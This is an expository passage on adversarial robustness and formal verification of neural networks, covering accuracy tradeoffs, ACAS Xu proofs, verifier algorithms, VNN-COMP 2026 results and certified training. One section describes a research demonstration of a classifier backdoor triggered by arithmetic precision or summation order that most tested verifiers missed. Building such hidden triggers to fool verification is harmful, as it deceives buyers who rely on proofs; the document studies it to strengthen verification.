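All the robust networks above are less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such a loss can be unavoidable, whatever the network and however much data it has. In their example, each input has a label y of +1 or −1. The first number in the input equals y with probability 95%, say, and −y otherwise. Another d numbers each equal ηy plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small. If η = 3/√d, the average of these d numbers has the same sign as y in 99.9% of cases, so it predicts y better than the first number does.

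An attacker who can change every number by 2η can shift the d weak numbers so that they centre on −ηy, and leave the first number alone. If the first number was correct, the altered input looks exactly like an ordinary input with label −y and a misleading first number, and no classifier can be right about both. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs. Misleading first numbers occur in 5% of inputs, so it errs on at most a fifth of those. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the altered inputs whose first number is correct, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95/0.05 × 1%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the first number has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, as long as 2η is less than 1.

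The argument applies only if permitted changes can make one class look like another. Yang and colleagues found that real image classes are well separated, so the argument may not apply to most photographs. The conflict is probably real, though, for the altered CIFAR-10 images that no longer show the labelled object.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) replied in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Under the usual definition of robust error, even a perfect model of the true class probabilities has some error if those probabilities vary within the perturbation set. They proposed comparing the network's output on each altered input with the true probabilities for that altered input. A perfect model then has neither standard nor robust error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

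This works as a definition, but it changes what counts as robust. In the example with the d weak numbers, the true probabilities for the altered input favour −y. The classifier with 99.9% ordinary accuracy would therefore count as robust under the new definition, even though the attacker changes its answer nearly every time. That may be reasonable if the altered input resembles the other class, but it does not help a user who needs the answer to stay the same under attack.

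*VanillaBench* measures the loss in practice by comparing each robust model's ordinary accuracy with that of the best ordinary model and that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. The average losses, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Dataset and limit | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture |
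|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, r = 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The matched figures are the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robust training, but 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. The estimated loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points when only the ten models with exact matches are counted. For many ImageNet networks, the comparison also uses ordinary models trained with their original recipes, although better recipes now exist, so it probably underestimates the loss.

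The same problem affects comparisons between designs. In the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of ResNet50 from 75.9% to 66.1%, and that of ConvNeXt-B from 83.8% to 77.1%. ViT-B lost much less, falling from 75.8% to 73.4%, but mostly because its starting accuracy was low. ViT-B does poorly when trained only on the standard ImageNet images. With prior training on a larger collection, it reached 84.6% without adversarial training.

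Adversarial training can also worsen or improve performance on other kinds of images. Liu and colleagues found that, with adversarial training, ConvNeXt-L's score on images with blur, noise and similar damage fell from 55.4 to 40.7, while its accuracy on sketches rose from 40.1% to 45.1%.

The effect of a robustness gain on ordinary accuracy depends on how the gain is achieved. For the widest network in the experiments by Wu, Chen and colleagues, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased accuracy under attack by 2.2 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 2.7. The better recipe of Singh and colleagues improved both for ConvNeXt-T, from 37.1% to 48.6% under attack and from 64.0% to 72.4% on ordinary images. Synthetic images also improved both on CIFAR-10.

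Such gains may still be too small for some uses. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) studied driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. Larger networks, transformer designs and newer training methods helped most when combined, but the harm from lower ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

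## Aircraft collision avoidance: what it takes to prove a property of a small network

Any accuracy measured under attack may be too high. A complete verifier, if it finishes, removes this doubt for one stated property of one network. Since 2017, researchers have tested verifiers on a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of these networks has about 13,000 parameters, while the WideResNet that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking has 366 million.

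### Forty-five networks and ten properties

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to keep its course or to turn. Its developers first stored the advice for every situation in a table, but the table is more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft electronics. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes.

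The advice depends on seven quantities. The developers limited two of them, the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, to a fixed set of values and trained one network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network receives the other five quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

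Earlier certification of the system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts any value within a continuous range, so these tests could miss an error between two tested situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore tried to prove ten properties. One states that if the other aircraft is directly ahead, within certain ranges of distance, heading and speed, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". To check this, a verifier searches those ranges for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, which would make it the network's output. The property holds if no such input exists.

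### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. It then repeats the following steps.

1. If a variable lies outside its permitted range, move it back and adjust others so that the equations still hold.
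2. If the two variables of a unit disagree, change one of them to match the other.
3. If the same unit has needed five such repairs, split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Keep computing tighter ranges for the variables. A unit whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split.

The search ends with a counterexample if all the variables agree, or with a proof if every case leads to a contradiction. Tighter ranges saved most of the work. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the units before the ranges determined the rest.

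Each property was tested on one to 45 networks. Some of the results are below, and each time is the total for all the networks on which the test finished.

| Property | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
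| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | unfinished for the one network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The longest completed proof for a single network took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, but Reluplex needed only seconds for some questions about small changes to an input. Katz and colleagues picked five inputs of one network and asked whether the advice could change if every number in the input moved by at most δ. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1. The network was the same, but a larger δ usually leaves more units undecided. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing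 two copies of a network, and succeeded only on small networks.

The counterexample in the table was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the fault lay in the property. It stated that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last, and Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable. A proof covers only the property as written, and none of the ten properties states that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That also depends on how the aircraft moves, and Katz and colleagues left the question for later work.

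### Why proof is hard

If n units are undecided, up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns remain. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so if all of them are undecided, there are up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. A good verifier avoids checking nearly all of these, but Katz and colleagues gave a reason to believe that no verifier can do so for every network.

Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit is enough to evaluate a clause:

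1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is 1, the maximum is 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0. A network can compute this for each of m clauses and add the results, so its output is m if and only if the inputs satisfy the whole formula. The property "the output is always below m" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a verifier usually considers whole ranges. A second output can exclude the values in between. For an input x from 0 to 1, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals 0 at both ends and is positive everywhere else. The second output is the sum of these expressions over all the inputs. If a counterexample must make this sum at most 0, each of its inputs must be 0 or 1, which stand for false and true.

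A program that could quickly decide every property of every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for all of these problems. Finding a counterexample is also in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. The problem is therefore NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class.

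### Attacking a network and training a robust one

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended the result to attacks on classifiers by showing that deciding whether an ℓ∞ set around an input contains an adversarial example is also NP-complete. They then considered the defender's problem of finding weights for which no permitted change to the input alters the network's answer. This problem is harder, even if the network has to be robust at only one input.

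Anybody can check an attack by running the network on the altered image, but checking a defender's proposed weights requires showing that no altered image fools the network, which may take exponential time. Robust training is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Most computer scientists believe this class is strictly larger than NP. If they are right, even a defender with a perfect and instant verifier would have no fast method that always finds robust weights.

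Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason attackers keep breaking new defences. It is a plausible partial explanation, but the theorem concerns guaranteed robustness in the worst case. It also requires limits on which weights the defender can choose, because a network with all weights at zero always gives the same answer and is trivially robust. The hard cases come from networks and limits built to imitate logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider how likely such cases are in practice.

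Worst-case results of this kind describe how effort grows across a family of problems, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, tests tools on 100 instances of the 3-SAT encoding with known answers. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible true/false assignments. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools answered all 100 correctly, each within a total time limit of less than three hours.

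Standard attacks can come close to the exact answer on small networks, even though finding that answer is hard in the worst case. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Marro and Lombardi computed the exact distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example and compared it with the best result of seven standard attacks. The attacks overestimated the distance by only about 2% to 5% on average. They also noted that a defender can reverse the imbalance between attacker and defender by running an exact attack on each input as it arrives and rejecting inputs that lie too close to another class. An attacker trying to pass this check faces the harder problem, but the defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

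### Bounding and branching

Most current verifiers combine two operations. They compute bounds on the output, and if the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases and compute again. Suppose a network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is at most 1. As in the earlier two-unit example, bounding each unit separately is too loose: these interval bounds give only y ≤ 2. (They are so quick, however, that they are also useful as part of a training loss.) Now split on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit is off and y = −x, again at most 1. The two cases cover everything, so y ≤ 1.

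Another way to improve the bound is to use straight lines in place of ranges. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then

α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1, so lines prove the property without a split, because they keep track of how each unit depends on x.

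Lines alone are not always enough. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

for the same range of x. Its lowest value is 0, and different methods give the following lower bounds.

| Method | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 |
| Lines with α = 0 | −1 |
| Lines with the best α | −0.5 |
| Lines after a split on the sign of x | 0 |

The input of the third unit runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is (x + 1)/4, and the lower bound on f must subtract twice this. With α = 0 for the first two units, the bound is −(x + 1)/2, which falls to −1. Choosing α = 0.5 for the first unit adds x/2, which makes the bound −0.5 for every x. After the split, if x is at least 0, the third unit's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Its upper line becomes x/2, and f is at least x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, the third unit is off and f = −x, which is at least 0. This one split settled all three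 units or tightened their bounds, just as Reluplex's splits often decided other units.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, automates this procedure and is named for two sets of numbers it adjusts. The first set contains a slope α for each undecided unit. The program improves these slopes by following the gradient of the bound, much as training improves weights. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early may leave the bound loose but cannot make it false.

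The β values handle splits on units deep inside a network. Splitting on the sign of x halves the range of inputs, but a unit in the fourth layer may be on in a complicated region of the input space. Let v be the unit's input. When v ≥ 0, subtracting β × v from a lower bound, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise the bound, so it remains valid. The program can then minimize over the whole original input range and still use the split.

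In the example, when x ≥ 0 and the third unit keeps its old line, the lower bound is x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2. This reaches −1 at x = −1, which is outside the case. Subtracting x/2 (β = 0.5) gives −0.5 for every x, the best lower bound this line allows within the case. The program searches for the β that gives the highest minimum.

Computing bounds of this kind takes only operations that a graphics processor does quickly, so it is practical to examine huge numbers of cases. The program also adds linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of units. For some smaller networks, it passes the problem and the tight ranges it has already computed to a general-purpose optimiser.

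### From days to seconds

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. The 186 ACAS Xu problems consist of the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, to keep the total for all 186 within six hours. According to Ladner and colleagues' totals, α,β-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, decided all 186, and PyRAT left at most one undecided. These problems include properties on which Reluplex had run for days or failed to finish.

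Newer hardware explains part of the gain, since all three tools used graphics processors. But nnenum, which did not use one, proved each of the first 28 properties on the list in 1 to 78 seconds. Branching also mattered a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, searches for a counterexample with PGD, then computes linear bounds and stops without branching if they are too loose. It decided only about half of the ACAS Xu problems.

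The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier for ImageNet with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties within six hours, although VGG-16 is 10,000 times as large as the networks on which Reluplex had run for days. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

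The results on the 18 VGG-16 problems do not show that the network is robust in general, because the problems cover few images. Some also allow hardly any change to the image, so bounds can decide most of the network's units without a split. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each, for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. The transformer benchmark excludes all properties that simple bounds could easily prove, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Still, they show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

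The form of a network can make a proof harder even if its behaviour stays the same. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. On a set of 120 problems, some original and some rewritten, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120, but Bright, another branch-and-bound tool, decided only 82. A designer who wants a provable network therefore has reason to limit the number of units that stay undecided within the perturbation set, which both training and architecture can influence.

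### Rounded arithmetic

A proof about ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) treats x as a real number, but a computer rounds, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The 32-bit format has the same problem from 2²⁴ onwards.

A verifier that rounds its calculations may prove something false about the ideal, unrounded network. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. Some verifiers avoid the problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

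But even a correct proof about the ideal network may not hold for the program that runs on a device. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact output, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed program can produce. They proved that interval arithmetic with outward rounding, a common technique, is theoretically sound but not practically sound if the order of additions can vary. The order often varies on graphics processors because they divide a sum among many parallel units. Their proof requires only a sum of fixed numbers, so any network that contains sums can have the problem.

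Szász and colleagues hid a detector in an MNIST classifier. The detector is a single unit that adds up fixed numbers. One detector computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect at the lower of two precisions. The result is 0 at that precision and 1 at the higher one, and the network uses it to switch between normal behaviour and wrong answers. With the same weights, the network had 98.11% accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic, or the reverse, depending on the version.

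Three other detectors respond to the order in which numbers are added. The first triggered the wrong answers in PyTorch, a standard software library, when the program processed one image at a time. Accuracy returned to 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time on a graphics processor. The second detector was active in only one of eight settings. The third was active in none, though some orders of addition would activate it.

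They then gave the altered networks to ten combinations of verifier, precision and processor, and checked how many missed the hidden behaviour.

| Detector | Combinations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, first | 0 of 10 |
| Order, second | 6 of 10 |
| Order, third | 10 of 10 |

Three of the ten used β-CROWN, an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the second detector to luck, such as wider ranges that happened to cover the bad output.

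These networks were built to deceive. In a network trained in good faith, rounding usually changes scores by tiny amounts, so a proof with a clear margin would probably still hold. The danger is greatest when a buyer receives weights from a supplier who knows what hardware the network will run on. For safety-critical uses such as aircraft, a demanding but clear remedy is to fix the precision, the rounding and the order of every sum in the deployed program, and to have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues did not build such a verifier. They also mention arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places, for which rounding errors have a known limit.

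### Tolerances and wrong answers

Rounding also makes it difficult to judge a competition between tools. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. In earlier editions, they accepted it if it met the conditions for a violation within a small tolerance. This tolerance enlarges the set of inputs and outputs that count as a violation, so one tool could correctly prove the property as written while another found a counterexample that the organisers accepted.

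The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated ranges. The organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. Ladner and colleagues concede that the fixed program also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software and the machine.

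A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. Over the main track, the tools did as follows.

| Tool | Accepted answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
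| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column also includes missing counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. α,β-CROWN made its error on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

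The organisers can usually expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, so an absence of recorded errors is limited evidence that the proofs are correct. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and infers from the results whether a property holds. This does not prove that the property holds, but the competition accepted 204 of SobolBox's answers that one did.

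The two small vision transformers raise the same problem. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but on a set of convolutional networks for CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require every tool to write out its proofs. Some research groups already have verifiers that produce proofs a separate program can check.

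## Training image classifiers so that their robustness can be proved

A verifier finishes quickly when most of a network's units are certain to stay on, or certain to stay off, throughout the perturbation set. Adversarial training is not designed to produce such units, and the resulting networks are usually too hard to verify, even if attacks on them rarely succeed. Certified training computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss at every step, instead of running an attack, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound, so the network becomes easier to verify as training goes on.

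Attacks can miss errors even in small networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a small convolutional network that still classified a handwritten 8 correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts, at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change to the image that made the network classify it as a 2.

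### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute a bound is to track the lowest and highest possible values of every unit from layer to layer. This is called interval bound propagation, or IBP. An example network has two inputs, the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output represents a wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so the answer is right when the output is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows.

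1. The input x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. The output lies between 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The true range is narrower. Both units are on, so the output equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which lies between −0.6 and −0.2. The network is therefore robust at this input, but the interval bound does not prove this because it reaches 0. To get 0, the first unit would need x₁ = 0.6 and the second would need x₁ = 0.4. The interval method does not account for both units depending on the same x₁.

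For a whole layer, it is convenient to describe the ranges by their midpoints μ and their radii r (half their widths). A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each range. The bounds for the entire network take about as much computation as two forward passes.

The absolute values also make the slack grow with depth, because they remove every cancellation between positive and negative weights. Suppose a deep network repeats the same step, replacing each pair of values (a, b) with (a − b, a + b), and adds constants that keep all its units on. The interval calculation adds the radii of each unit's two inputs, so the interval radius doubles at every layer. The true radius doubles only at every other layer, because the effects of a and b partly cancel. After two layers,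 the intervals are twice as wide as the true ranges, as in the example above. After ten layers, the interval radius is 1,024ε and the true radius is 32ε, so the intervals are 32 times too wide.

### Training on the interval bound

Bounds this loose would be useless for most networks, but training can change the network so that the bounds become tighter. In the example, a network with a single hidden unit, ReLU(x₂), and an outgoing weight of −2 computes the same output, and interval arithmetic gives its exact output range, −0.6 to −0.2. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + eᵈ), where d is the wrong class's score minus the right class's. At the worst true value, d = −0.2, the loss is 0.598 for both networks. At the interval bound, it is 0.693 for the first network and 0.598 for the second. Training on the bound therefore favours the second network, while adversarial training favours neither.

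Gowal and colleagues minimised

κ × (loss on the ordinary image) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the interval bound)

With more than two classes, the second loss uses the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class. During training, κ fell from 1 to 1/2 while ε rose from 0 to its target, and the rise in ε had to be slow. The method also combines the last layer with the comparison between classes, which avoids some of the slack from computing each score's range separately.

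To watch the bounds tighten, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 13 points in a plane. They sampled many inputs around one point to see which outputs were possible. The interval box was at first far larger than the region containing these outputs, but fitted it more closely as training went on.

The results on images are consistent with this. The table below shows accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, and certified accuracy from intervals alone and from a complete verifier. If the verifier had not finished an image after ten minutes, it switched to a faster, incomplete method. Images that still had no proof counted as failures.

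| Dataset and ε | Ordinary images | PGD | Proved by intervals | Proved by complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2% | 54.9% | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5% | 34.8% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

At ε = 8/255, the complete verifier proves only half a point more than interval bounds do, so the network has adapted almost completely to the interval bounds. The gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy is 2.7 points. At ε = 2/255, the interval bounds are looser and the complete verifier is more useful.

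Interval training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gave 49.5%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training of the same kinds of network and 79.7% for adversarial training at 8/255. The interval method penalizes all movement that it cannot rule out. Accuracy probably falls because this forces the network to give up features that depend on cancellation between units, even if those features are useful and no permitted change could exploit them.

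Interval training takes less computation than adversarial training. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval training and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven-step PGD. This let Gowal and colleagues train networks with up to 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and one with 8 million parameters on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The ImageNet network had 6.1% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255, the first result on ImageNet clearly better than always giving the same answer, which would be right 0.1% of the time.

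### Mixing an attack with a bound

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an interval bound overestimates it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, combined the two in a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises

(1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image) + α × (loss at the interval bound)

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. In the two-input example, an attack would find the true worst case, with a loss of 0.598, and the interval loss is 0.693, so α = 0.5 gives 0.646. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN.)

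As α increases, ordinary accuracy falls steadily. Certified accuracy can rise at first, because the verifier can prove robustness that it would miss at a smaller α, and then fall as the network classifies fewer images correctly. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best compromise was an α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. A complete verifier can make up for loose intervals when ε is small, but it is less effective when ε is large, so the network itself has to be easier to bound. Even an α of 0.01 can have a large effect, because interval losses can be very large. If the attack loss is 1 and the interval loss is 50, the interval term contributes about a third of the total.

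De Palma and colleagues compared their results with the best published ones for pure interval training.

| Dataset and ε | Interval training: ordinary | Interval training: certified | MTL-IBP: ordinary | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.1% | 56.2% | 80.1% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.0% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.4% | 19.9% | 37.6% | 26.1% |

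TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The mixture greatly improves both kinds of accuracy at the two smaller limits. At 8/255, it raises ordinary accuracy by 4.4 points but certified accuracy by only 0.5. All the MTL-IBP figures are probably slightly too high because De Palma and colleagues, as is customary in the field, chose their settings on the same images they used for the final results.

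The exact form of the mixture seems to matter little. De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the scores before computing the loss, and averaging the logarithms of the two losses. An older method, SABR, computes interval bounds for a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole perturbation set. With careful tuning, these three methods and the weighted sum of the two losses gave similar results. Other training details mattered more. Fan and Li (2021) had used the same sum with α = 0.5 but trained the network layer by layer, and interval bounds proved robustness for only 26.2% of images at ε = 8/255. With the same α, a special initialisation and added regularisation, De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6%.

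Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) reached a different conclusion about CIFAR-10 in *Veriphi*, reporting far more proofs for an adversarially trained network than for an interval-trained one. Their experiment is too unreliable to support this. They trained the first network with ε = 8/255 and the second with only 2/255. On MNIST, the certified accuracy of their interval-trained network rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. This should be impossible, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. Differences between random samples of 512 images cannot explain a rise of 60 points.

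### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Although interval bounds are loose, training on tighter ones often gives worse results. Gowal and colleagues compared interval training with a method by Wong and colleagues that uses linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, both reached a certified accuracy of 50.0% at ε = 2/255, but at 8/255 interval training reached 32.0% and the linear-bound method 20.8%. CROWN-IBP, which trains on a mixture of linear and interval bounds, also trails pure interval training in the figures collected by De Palma and colleagues, with 33.4% against 35.0% at 8/255.

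Part of the difference comes from computation. The method with linear bounds took two minutes per pass on the small MNIST network, compared with 3.5 seconds for intervals, and Gowal and colleagues could not use it on their largest architecture. Jovanović and colleagues (2021) identified two further reasons in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, both about how the bound responds to changes in the weights.

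One is discontinuity. CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, bounds a ReLU from below by a straight line whose slope depends on the range of the unit's input z. If z ranges from −1 to slightly less than 1, the line is 0, but if the upper end is slightly more than 1, the line is z, whose lowest value is −1. A tiny change to the weights can thus make the lower bound on this unit jump from 0 to −1. Training follows the gradient of the bound, which does not reflect such jumps. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

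The other reason is sensitivity. A small change to the weights can change the bound a great deal, even without a jump, so a training step that should lower the loss may overshoot. A bound called DeepZ is continuous, and it is tighter than intervals because it tracks how different units depend on the same inputs, but it trains poorly. Jovanović and colleagues measured its sensitivity during training and found it was high from very early on. They also found discontinuities in CROWN, a version of CROWN-IBP and a bound called hBox, but none in intervals or DeepZ.

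Their explanation fits the methods they compared, although bounds also differ in other ways that could affect training. It suggests using a smooth, loose bound during training and a tight one for the final proof, as developers usually do when they combine interval training with a complete verifier.

De Palma and colleagues then asked whether a training loss works best when it is as close as possible to the true worst-case loss. They trained networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the rest to compare values of α. Nobody could compute the true worst-case loss, so they approximated it by running a verifier for 15 seconds on each pair of classes. The best network at ε = 2/255 came from a loss that overestimated the worst-case loss on average, and the best at 8/255 came from one that underestimated it. Closeness to the worst-case loss therefore does not determine how well a training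 loss works, at least for these mixtures.

### A wider network with fewer proofs

For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP. They use the seven-layer convolutional design CNN-7, in a standard and a wider version. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues report the certified accuracy and the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. The network may or may not be robust at those images, so its true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts.

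| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary images | Certified | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
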